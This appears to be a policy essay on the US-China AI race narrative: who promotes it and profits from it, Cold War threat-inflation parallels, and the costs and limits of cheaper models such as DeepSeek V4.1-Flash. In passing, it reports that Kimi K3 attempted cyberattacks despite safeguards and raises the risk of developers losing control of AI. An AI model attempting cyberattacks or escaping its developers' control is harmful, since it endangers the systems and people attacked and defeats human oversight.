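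So a careful side can reduce the danger by racing with money, talent or chips, as long as it stays careful. Staying careful is difficult in a close race, as Armstrong's model suggests. Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026 is some evidence of this, since he presumably would not have needed to make it if the race to the top had worked as he hoped.

It is also unclear which country is more careful. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks, and Moonshot can't recall the weights it has published. China's binding rules deal largely with political content and security, and a model could satisfy them and still escape control. But the American reviews are voluntary, and in early 2025 the Trump administration set out to dismiss all probationary federal employees, who included most of those working on AI, according to Rendall and colleagues. Americans may be right to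 trust Anthropic more than Moonshot, but a government that races will speed up its least careful company as well as its most careful one.

Finishing first may not end the danger either. Armstrong's model stops when the first team wins, but a careless developer could finish a few months later and lose control of its own AI. The winner could prevent this only by shutting down everyone else's programme, so the argument depends on a decisive strategic advantage after all. Bauschard asks how China would react to the United States gaining one, and why anyone should assume the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to provide it.

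A careful developer can also help without winning the race. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet warhead that was stolen or used by accident would have endangered Americans too. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing methods of controlling AI in the same way. A laboratory needs access to powerful models to develop such methods, which is a reason to stay near the frontier. But it can publish them even if it is in second place, and a rival that also wants to keep control of its AI has good reason to use them.

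## Who promotes the idea of a race, and who gains from it

Companies that say safety rules will let China win the race usually have other reasons to dislike the rules. Since 2017, people have also cited the race when asking for weapons contracts, research money, chip controls, chip sales and an end to state AI laws. The China specialist Samm Sacks told Transformer that this is an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

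Yi-Ling Liu wrote that article to summarize *When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 paper by Liu, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim on how technology companies have used the race. Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, had already written a chapter called *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. Rendall and colleagues quote its conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". This conclusion is about who tells the story, and it could be correct even if the story were true.

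### From Facebook to the Pentagon

The best-known early version of the race idea came from Vladimir Putin, who said in September 2017 that whoever led in AI would lead the world. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites the remark as typical of growing talk of an "arms race". China's State Council had published its AI plan two months earlier, and American defence circles had noticed. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a contest at least as consequential as the space race.

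Liu cites a *New Yorker* report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". No evidence of such a project has emerged since.

Mark Zuckerberg cited competition from China to defend his company rather than to raise money. In 2018 senators summoned him to explain how Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned them of a "real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies, and said that restricting innovations such as facial recognition would leave America behind. Two years earlier he had been courting the Chinese government, and had jogged around Tiananmen Square. In August 2026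 he was still recommending actions that "slow geopolitical rivals".

Other companies made the same case against other rules. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, says opponents used it against several proposals, including a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of antitrust reforms and an AI accountability bill. None passed at the time. But most bills in Congress fail, and these also faced plenty of opposition for other reasons, so nobody can say how many votes the argument about China changed.

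*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, finds that industry witnesses often invoked national rivalry and that several senators then took up the theme. One witness, the head of DeepMedia, warned against copying China's regulations. Senators could therefore hear both that regulation would let China overtake America and that it would make America more like China. A lobbyist can use either argument, but the two are hard to reconcile, because heavy regulation of AI would also slow China down.

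Defence companies wanted the government to spend more. Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, a software company with many military customers, said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which prepares data for training models, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Later figures strongly suggest the opposite for total spending, since American companies invested five times as much as Chinese ones in 2025. Wang may have meant only military spending, which outsiders can't check because China doesn't publish a military AI budget.

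The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale got a $249 million deal in 2022. OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses in January 2024, and Google dropped its ban on weapons a year later. Both companies stood to gain a new market. But the armed forces have since found real uses for AI, so some of the claims made to sell it to them may also have been good advice.

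### Officials, funders and investors

In 2021 a national commission on AI and security told Congress that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans". Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired it, and many of its members came from the industry. The commission called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, more federal research money, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial suppliers, and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment. The Pentagon's request for AI money only slightly more than doubled, but the US government imposed the equipment controls in October 2022.

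Some of the people behind the chip controls had no chips or contracts to sell. Liu cites a *Wired* report that traces much of the work to a few officials who knew one another from the White House science office and CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. One of them, Jason Matheny, had worked for Schmidt's commission and had earlier studied risks of human extinction at Oxford. After ChatGPT appeared, several members of the Biden administration came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate permanently. Anyone who believes that will want to keep the best chips from a rival, whether or not they have a financial stake.

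Open Philanthropy acted on the same worry. The foundation spends Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's money, largely on preventing global catastrophes. It funded CSET, RAND and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Its aims were not commercial, but it had ties to the companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million, and the foundation's founder joined Anthropic in 2025.

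Investors are easier to suspect. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a 2024 essay calling for a trillion-dollar build-out of chips and power plants, then started a hedge fund that mostly invests in chips, energy and data centres. Liu puts the fund's size at over $1.5 billion. Aschenbrenner may have written the essay to sell the fund, or he may have started the fund because he sincerely expected the build-out and wanted to own a piece of it. Betting on the build-out would have been foolish if he thought the whole idea was nonsense.

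Officials also had something to gain from the idea. Under Joe Biden, rivalry with China helped justify expensive industrial policy after much of his social programme had failed in Congress, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). Under Donald Trump, several officials in charge had ties to companies with a stake in the outcome. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had been a managing director at Scale AI, and Jacob Helberg, a senior official at the State Department, had advised Palantir's chief executive. David Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund.

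Politicians with no such connections talk much the same way. Arbel and Tokson quote Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warning that a country trailing China in AI would also trail it "economically, militarily, scientifically, educationally". Voters don't punish politicians for wanting to beat China, and a senator who doubts the race has to explain a more complicated position than the one voters have already heard.

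### What the argument won against regulation

California's SB 1047 would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that asked Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but he said he did so because it covered models based on their size and cost instead of the risks of how people used them. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, although by then China was, if anything, closer behind.

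OpenAI made the widest use of the argument in March 2025, when the White House asked for ideas for its AI plan. The company mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission and used it to support every proposal. It wanted faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI, and freedom to train on copyrighted work, which it presented as a matter of national security. Abiri quotes its warning of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", a date that comes from China's own 2017 plan. The White House plan, published in July, promised faster permits and more government use of AI, and it discouraged state regulation. The dispute over copyright stayed largely in the courts.

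The industry's biggest request was a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 as part of a large budget bill. Arbel and Tokson collected some of the arguments for it. The head of a trade association called the ban "important in the race against China", a lobbyist said that separate state laws "will only slow us down", and advertisements warned against letting China "get the upper hand". The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran its own advertisements on Facebook and television about protecting America's edge.

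In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to take the ban out. Republicans who wanted their states to keep laws protecting children and musicians had turned against it, and talk of China didn't win them back. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so the industry got part of what it wanted without Congress. The vote still shows a limit to what Sacks called the open secret. Invoking China seems to work best when politicians are already inclined to agree, or when lobbyists only need to prevent action.

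The order on safety reviews for new models is harder to interpret. Trump postponed it in May 2026 and signed a version with a much shorter review in June. The change suited companies that complain about delay. Trump talks about staying ahead of China, but he also dislikes regulation in general, and it is unclear from the postponement which argument persuaded him.

### Paying for the message

After the Senate vote, the industry put money into elections. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a campaign group that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It began with $100 million and promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", as Fortune (2025) reported. That sum is about 0.2% of what Anthropic and OpenAI together might spend on compute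 in a good year, but it is very large for a congressional primary.

The group doesn't always mention AI in its advertisements, so viewers may not learn that AI companies care who wins. Before the Texas primary in March 2026, one of its offshoots ran an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate, that praised him as a "MAGA warrior" and said only that he would support technology investment in Texas to "defeat China", according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

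Leading the Future also has a non-profit arm, Build American AI, which initially aimed mainly to replace state regulation with federal regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in *Wired* that the group was paying influencers for posts. It had first promoted American AI in general and then moved on to China. A marketing agency offered $5,000 for a TikTok video and supplied sample scripts, one of which ended "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" The agency was looking for women who post about family and lifestyle to left-leaning audiences, according to *The Influence Machine*, a blog post about the campaign.

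The videos didn't tell viewers who had paid for them. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026) calls this "laundering" the industry's talking points. The group campaigns against the big technology companies, but its complaint is fair. A viewer who doesn't know that a mother of three is reading a $5,000 script may take her worry about China as evidence of public opinion, when it shows only what the industry would like people to think.

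People who fear AI also buy influence. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, spent $8 million on advertising in important states, including films in which mothers describe their children's suicides, according to Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026) ("Who Is Making Us Anxious About AI?"). The German physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who makes popular science videos, said in September 2026 that a lobbying firm had offered her money to say that AI would destroy humanity. The script specified which papers to cite and how frightened to look. She refused, and the firm wouldn't tell her who its client was.

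### One race, opposite policies on chips

Anthropic and Nvidia both say America must win, but for two years they have asked the government for opposite policies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first, so he wanted tighter chip controls. Nvidia called the controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

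Each company's position suits its business. Anthropic buys chips and competes with Chinese models, so export controls weaken its rivals and leave more chips for American customers. Nvidia sells chips. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), it had to write off billions of dollars of inventory when the government began to require licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China under the earlier rules.

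According to Phenomenal World, no big technology company dared to suggest selling China the best American chips when the White House was collecting ideas for its AI plan in March 2025. By July, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, had persuaded Trump in person to allow H20 sales, arguing that it was better for China to depend on American chips than to do without them. Security officials from Trump's first term called the decision a "strategic misstep" that endangered America's lead. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, then said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The remark was poorly received in China, where people remember the opium trade, and Chinese officials told companies to stop buying the chip.

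More than 80 influencers on X have probably taken money to promote articles that defend chip sales to China or attack "AI doomers", according to Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (November 2026). *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* (Radauskas, 2026) reported that some of the posts also attacked Anthropic. Most of the posts didn't mention any payment. One that did was an advertisement for Build American AI, the group that had paid for warnings about China in the spring. That doesn't prove that Build American AI or Nvidia paid for the posts about chips, but the same marketing business seems to have carried both messages.

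People draw opposite conclusions from the same premise depending on whether they think winning means reaching AGI first or selling the most technology. Race talk is popular partly because it lets people avoid saying which they mean.

Nvidia also promotes a version of the race to countries that can't win it. It coined the phrase "sovereign AI" for a nation's ability to produce AI with its own data, workforce and infrastructure. The AI Now Institute points out that governments building their own infrastructure would be new customers for Nvidia, and could help replace lost sales if the big American cloud companies ever bought less. A finance minister who is told that the country must have its own AI should probably ask whether the speaker sells chips, though the country might need chips even if the speaker does.

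### Bombers, missiles and a real bomb

Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. The Cold War provides two famous examples, but also cases in which the threat was real.

| American fear | Estimate at the time | What turned out |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet long-range bombers | Up to 800 by 1960 | Fewer than 200 |
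| Soviet intercontinental missiles | Up to 500 by the early 1960s | About four ready for use in 1961 |
| First Soviet atomic bomb | Most likely in 1953 | August 1949 |

The "bomber gap" began when Western observers saw new Soviet bombers at air displays in the mid-1950s and assumed many more were coming. The US Air Force, which wanted more bombers of its own, produced some of the highest estimates, and in 1956 Congress gave it about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested. Photographs from U-2 spy planes then showed far fewer bombers at Soviet bases than the estimates implied.

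The idea of a "missile gap" took hold after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary, said that official estimates of Soviet missiles were much too low. One of his sources was a former aide who had become an executive at Convair, which made America's Atlas missile. Nikita Khrushchev made the claim more believable by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. The next year, satellite photographs showed that the United States was well ahead, but his government kept building missiles. Many historians think the Soviet Union's weakness in long-range missiles was one reason Khrushchev put shorter-range ones in Cuba.

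People who gain from promoting a race can still be right about the rival, as the physicist Edward Teller was about the hydrogen bomb. After the first Soviet atomic test, a committee under Robert Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme to build this far more powerful weapon. Teller, who had wanted to build one for years, argued that the Soviet Union would do so whatever America did. He had much to gain, and in 1952 he and his allies got a new weapons laboratory at Livermore in California. But Soviet scientists had started work before President Truman decided to go ahead, and they tested their first thermonuclear device in August 1953, nine months after the first big American test. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design it, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.

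Somebody stood to profit in all of these cases, so asking who would profit could not have told them apart. Evidence outside the interested parties' control settled each one. For the bombers and missiles it was photographs, and for the atomic bomb it was radioactive dust that an American aircraft collected over the Pacific.

The evidence on Chinese models is much better than the evidence on Soviet missiles was in 1957, because anyone with enough chips can test Kimi K3, and people with no stake in Moonshot have done so. The claim that China is a serious competitor a few months behind is therefore closer to the case of the atomic bomb, where the rival was real. The claim that Beijing is sprinting towards superintelligence looks more like the missile gap, since it rests largely on stated ambitions and American guesses. Chinese companies also do some boasting, as Khrushchev did, by choosing which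 benchmarks they publish. But the missile comparison is imperfect, because a decision to pursue superintelligence could start with a few meetings, which would be harder to detect than launch sites that a satellite can photograph.

### How much a speaker's motive should count

A claim is less informative when the speaker has a motive to make it, though the motive doesn't make it false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that China is about to overtake the United States. Suppose also that an American AI company that wants lighter regulation would warn of this 95 percent of the time if it were true, and 80 percent of the time if it were not. The company's warning should raise the listener's estimate only to about 54 percent (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80)). The same warning from an independent tester who is right four times out of five should raise it to 80 percent.

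A denial from the same company would be much stronger evidence than its warning. Suppose the company would deny the threat 5 percent of the time if it were real and 20 percent of the time if it weren't. A denial should then lower the probability that the threat is real from 50 percent to 20 percent. These numbers are invented, but people do learn most from a company when it says something against its own interests.

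Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026 appears to go against his company's interests, since Anthropic sells frontier models and was about to sell shares. Huxiu's essay takes a more cynical view, arguing that Anthropic profits from defining the danger. Its example is Project Glasswing, under which the company announced that AI had crossed a dangerous threshold and offered a restricted model to 12 organisations for $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also offered up to $100 million of free use, which weakens the argument that it was exploiting fear for profit. Still, a slowdown that kept everyone in their present positions would suit a company near the front, so it would hurt Anthropic less than it first appears.

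Motives are also a poor guide because race talk combines several claims. A lobbyist may say that Chinese models are close behind, that Beijing wants to dominate the world with AGI, and that a state safety law would allow it to. The first claim is well supported and the second is doubtful. The third depends on what the law costs, and the laws that California and New York have passed cost very little. A reader who dismisses the lobbyist as a paid voice will reject the good claim along with the bad ones, while one who finds the first claim sound may wrongly accept the rest.

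Ó hÉigeartaigh doesn't dismiss all of what he calls a fiction. Amadori and colleagues quote him as saying it is plausible that AI will at some point let the leading country keep and consolidate its advantage indefinitely. He objects mainly to the claim that China is already racing for that advantage, which is a disagreement about evidence and doesn't depend on who funds whom.

### Who gains from denying a race

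Chinese state media welcomed the *Wired* story. People's Daily's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (June 2026) presented the influencer campaign as part of how America "hypes" a Chinese AI threat. China Daily followed with a video, *一条视频5000美金，AI巨头雇人骂中国？* ("$5,000 a Video: Are AI Giants Hiring People to Attack China?", July 2026). Both report the main facts of the campaign correctly. But a company can pay somebody to say something true, so the payments don't show that the threat is imaginary. Beijing has an interest in persuading Americans that it is imaginary, because they would then have less reason to support chip controls.

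Chinese developers also gain when foreign customers worry less about a race, because it is then easier to sell them a cheaper model that is a few months behind. DeepSeek and Alibaba would rather have these customers compare prices than choose sides. Nvidia wants Washington to believe in a race for market share but not in a race to AGI, because selling chips to China would be reckless in a race to AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who takes a similar view, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

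British critics of the race framing also have a stake in the debate. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes a collection of essays from a Cambridge project on AI and geopolitics, whose contributors argue that the race framing narrows political choices and can become self-fulfilling. They may well be right, but British experts also have a good reason to prefer a description in which other countries matter, because Britain can't win a race between two superpowers.

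Supporters of the race also use arguments about motives. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists in spring 2026 to call for international cooperation on AI, the head of the American Edge Project said that Chinese propagandists were trying to stop Americans from building data centres, and that politicians who wanted more regulation were "walking right into it". He could make this argument without showing that Sanders was wrong about AI, because it depended only on whether Beijing would be pleased. Meta, which funds his group, would welcome more data centres and less regulation. An opponent could dismiss Abiri's case against deregulation in the same way because he teaches at Peking University's law school, but his employer doesn't affect the accuracy of his figures on American investment and Chinese regulation.

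Liu's article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which also funds the centre that employs Liu as a resident journalist. The same foundation supported CSET and RAND while they helped to shape the Biden administration's thinking about a race to AGI, and it now supports some of the best-known criticism of that thinking. It may simply fund people who take AI seriously and let them disagree. Judging the two sides by their funding would mean distrusting both, and would not show whether China is racing.

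## Smaller and cheaper models

Matching the frontier would cost a country the size of Switzerland roughly $46 billion a year. Few governments will pay that, whatever they think of the race, so most will rely on models that are smaller, a few months older, or both. These models cost far less to build and run. A country that plans around them needs to know what they do badly and who will make the next ones.

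### How developers make a model cheaper

DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, combines most of the methods in use. It has 552 billion parameters, which is small only compared with much larger models such as Kimi K3. But it uses just 16 billion of them to write each token and 8 billion to read one, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

This is possible because the model is a mixture of experts. Most of its parameters are in separate blocks called experts. At each layer, a small router scores the experts and uses only the highest-scoring few for each token. According to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model, the router picks 6 of 384 experts, and one additional expert handles every token. Processing input takes less compute than generating output because most of the input skips the upper half of the layers.

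Storing numbers less precisely saves memory, but a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number. To reduce the rounding error, DeepSeek gives each group of 32 weights its own scale, so the 16 values can cover a narrow range in one group and a wide range in another. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the company's previous models, also describes training the model to work despite the rounding. Late in training, the software keeps a precise copy of the weights but calculates with rounded ones.

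At 16 bits (two bytes) each, 552 billion parameters take up 1,104 gigabytes, which fills eight Nvidia chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each. At four bits they would take up 276 gigabytes and fit on two chips, but V4.1-Flash won't, because some of its weights use eight bits and it has a separate lookup table with another 196 billion parameters. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter in use, so a model that used all 552 billion would need 1.1 trillion operations, while V4.1-Flash needs about 32 billion, or 3 percent as many. The mixture of experts doesn't save any memory, because the next token may need different experts.

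A model also needs memory for each conversation, because it stores data on every token it has read to avoid processing the whole text again for each new word. V4.1-Flash stores 890 bytes per token, so a million tokens take 0.9 gigabytes. At the rate of DeepSeek's first model, they would take about 390 gigabytes.

Distillation makes a model better without making it bigger. DeepSeek first trains specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding. The student model then writes its own answers, and at each token the relevant specialist supplies a probability for every possible next token, of which there are more than 100,000. Training reduces the sum of p × log(p/q) over all of them, where p is the student's probability and q the specialist's. The sum is zero only when the two agree. The student learns more this way than from a correct answer alone, because it also finds out which wrong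 answers were nearly right. V4.1-Flash had more than 40 teachers. (A company that covertly distils a rival's model usually sees only the text of the answers, so it learns less from each one.)

A developer can also train a model for a narrow job. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments, explains that a specialised model avoids the cost of learning irrelevant material, but needs good data and subject experts, which many public bodies lack. Adapting an open model costs far less than training one from scratch. Singapore's SEA-LION models, for example, cover languages such as Burmese, Lao and Khmer, which many global models handle poorly. More training can also make up for a model's smaller size. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that DeepSeek trained its small V4-Flash further without changing the design, and that it then beat the much larger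 V4-Pro on independent tests.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek became famous for the cost of training V3, which it released in December 2024, a month before R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts that cost at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Nearly all of this was for the main training run, which would have taken 54 days on the company's 2,048 chips. Training the model to handle long texts took 119,000 chip-hours, and the remaining training took 5,000.

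The number is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard formulas to predict that a model of V3's size should need about 2.5 million chip-hours. V3 was efficient, but its compute use was in line with those formulas.

DeepSeek's report says that the $5.6 million figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes salaries and the price of the chips, which would be about $60 million at an assumed $30,000 each. V3 learned some of its reasoning from one of the R1 models, and the cost of training that model isn't included either. The figure covers only part of the cost of one model, so it isn't comparable with the billions that an American company spends on research.

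Olmo 3 is an American model with 32 billion parameters, and its developers preferred to report time rather than cost. *Olmo 3* (2025) says that training and evaluation took about 56 days on 1,024 chips, which would cost $2.8 million at $2 per chip-hour. Even these figures mostly reflect applying a recipe that the developers had already worked out.

DeepSeek's 2026 models show that the same money now buys more. Training V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens should have taken about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations, 1.3 times as many as V3. At V3's training speed and hardware rental price, that would have cost $7 million. V4.1-Flash has a third as many parameters as V4-Pro but was about as good before the final stage of training.

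But $7 million is probably an even smaller part of the true cost than $5.6 million was. V3 used only 0.2 percent of its chip-hours after the main run and the long-text training. But V4.1-Flash needed its 40 teacher models, and DeepSeek now trains models by having them practise on sealed-off test computers. A single cluster can run hundreds of thousands of these at once.

### Prices and scores

In September 2026, V4.1-Flash cost about a fortieth as much per output token as Claude Opus 5. The prices below come from Franzen (2026), a VentureBeat article on the model's launch, and the scores, in percent, come from DeepSeek's report.

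| | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a million tokens | $5 | $4 | $3 | $0.15 |
| Writing a million tokens | $25 | $20 | $15 | $0.60 |
| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 74.0 | 73.0 | 67.5 | 74.2 |
| Office workflows (AutomationBench) | 50.3 | 45.8 | 46.7 | 54.8 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 89.1 | 88.8 | 88.3 | 90.6 |
| Harder command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 51.8 | 39.9 | 12.6 | 31.2 |
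| Difficult academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 56.3 | 44.5 | 43.5 | 36.8 |

DeepSeek doubles its prices during Chinese working hours. American companies also sell cheap models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which costs $0.20 for reading and $1.20 for writing.

The two Terminal-Bench rows are the most informative. On the older version, all four models are within three points. On the newer one, Opus 5 beats V4.1-Flash by 20 points and Kimi K3 by nearly 40. DeepSeek attributes its gap to tasks that need expert scientific knowledge. Developers have also had more time to train for the older version. CAISI had already found that DeepSeek's choice of tests made V4 Pro look better than it was.

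DeepSeek estimates that V4.1-Flash can complete "over 95% of real-world tasks". That may be about right for everyday coding and office work, but there is no complete list of real-world tasks, and the remaining 5% probably includes some of the most valuable ones.

### What small models still do badly

Small models have trouble remembering facts. *DeepSeek-V4* compares V4-Flash with V4-Pro, which has more than five times as many parameters. With no limit on reasoning time, V4-Flash scored 94.8 percent on a mathematics competition and V4-Pro scored 95.2. On short factual questions, V4-Flash scored 34.1 percent, V4-Pro 57.9, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 75.6. Reasoning can't supply a date that a model never stored, though it can help the model work out a proof. It raised V4-Flash's mathematics score from 40.8 to 94.8 percent, but its factual score only from 23.1 to 34.1.

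Small models are therefore best at jobs where the input contains the facts, such as summarising a file, translating a letter or answering questions from a set of documents. Lu and colleagues describe a Singaporean agency that uses a language model with a private database to analyse 30,000 customer cases every quarter. The agency bought its model, but the same design would suit a small one, since the database supplies the facts.

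Coding has improved the most. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich. Neither is small, but V4.1-Flash beats Kimi K3 on most of the coding tests, and its input tokens cost a twentieth as much and its output tokens a twenty-fifth as much.

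Cybersecurity work still needs frontier models. On ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn software flaws into attacks, V4.1-Flash scored 15.3 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 33.7 percent. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model six to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. Open models were also about seven months behind at judging from photographs how far someone had got in assembling IKEA furniture, a skill that matters for using AI to guide robots or repairs.

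### How long a result takes to reach a laptop or phone

None of the models in the price table will run on an ordinary laptop. The best gaming graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, has 32 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 64 billion parameters at four bits each. Epoch AI found that models small enough for this card matched frontier models from six to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to train towards particular benchmarks.

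Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash has 35 billion parameters, which take up about 18 gigabytes at four bits per parameter. After its release in February 2026, it scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level by April 2025, so the lag was at least ten months. The score is for the version running on Alibaba's own servers, and compressing the model to fit on a gaming card might lower its score slightly.

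Models that run on phones are further behind. Tunguz (2026) calculates in *Pocket Power* that Google's Gemma 4 E4B, which runs on a phone, matched OpenAI's GPT-4o after 23 months. Tunguz also puts the lag for laptops at only three to four months, which is hard to believe when models that run on a desktop gaming card are six to 12 months behind. Both figures from Tunguz depend on one coding benchmark.

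The newest models may take longer to shrink. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) expects a model as good as GLM-5.2 to run on one RTX 5090 in roughly 18 months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) finds that GLM-5.2 matched an American model from 3.4 months earlier, so matching a new American model on that card would take about 21 months, or two years using CAISI's longer estimate of the lag. Compression also has limits. Developers remove whole sections of a network to fit it on a phone, but models stored at two bits or fewer learn quite differently from the originals (Edge AI and Vision Alliance, *On-Device LLMs in 2026*).

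A model that runs on the device itself is most useful to soldiers, field engineers and others who can't rely on a connection. A hospital or tax office has less need for one, because it can run a larger model in a local data centre and let staff reach it from any laptop.

### Who pays for the frontier

Distillation requires a teacher model, which somebody has to pay to develop. Y. Tony Yang argues in Asia Times that distillation and clever engineering can close gaps but can't produce "the next paradigm". The history of reasoning models supports this, since DeepSeek released R1 only after OpenAI had released o1. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro was three to six months behind the best American models in reasoning.

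Keeping AI progress going is a poor reason for France or Japan to build a frontier model. Progress would stop if every developer waited for someone else to go first, but American companies will keep building frontier models whatever France or Japan does, and their customers already cover a good part of the cost. The main risk for a country that relies on other countries' models is that developers might stop releasing good open ones.

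American companies could keep their best models to themselves, or Chinese developers could stop publishing theirs. Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through Alibaba's own service. DeepSeek is preparing to list on the Shanghai stock exchange, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*, and shareholders may ask why it gives its main product away. Cheap models also hurt the companies that make them. On the day DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, shares in the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax fell more than 8 percent.

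The gap may already be widening slightly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that open models had fallen a little further behind closed ones since October 2025, though Kimi K3 and V4.1-Flash came out after that report. If the supply stopped, a country would keep every model it had downloaded. The hospital could carry on for years with a model that reads scans well, but the bank's security team would be in trouble within months.

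### When everyone uses a cheap model

A low price per token can still add up to a large bill. Suppose the imaginary state with a GDP of $1 trillion has 5 million workers, and each uses a model to read a million tokens and write 100,000 on each of 250 working days a year. At September's prices, V4.1-Flash would cost $260 million a year and Claude Opus 5 would cost $9.4 billion. If AI agents took over more of the work and used ten times as many tokens, the bills would be $2.6 billion and $94 billion. Discounts for rereading the same text would reduce both, but V4.1-Flash would still be the only one the state could easily afford to give everybody. Even its larger bill is only about 6 percent of the cost of matching the frontier.

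Tokens may not be the main expense in research. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) reports a total cost of $7,703 for a project in which AI agents worked on computer models of living cells. DeepSeek's models cost $3,339, and 2,020 hours of chip time cost $4,040. A free language model would have cut the total by less than half, because the experiments would still have needed chips.

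Prices can also rise. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, but by mid-2026 demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. DeepSeek quadrupled its prices in August, then cut them by up to 32 percent in September. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, the price of a million output tokens from V4.1-Flash ranged from $0.11 to $0.60 within ten days in November, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026).

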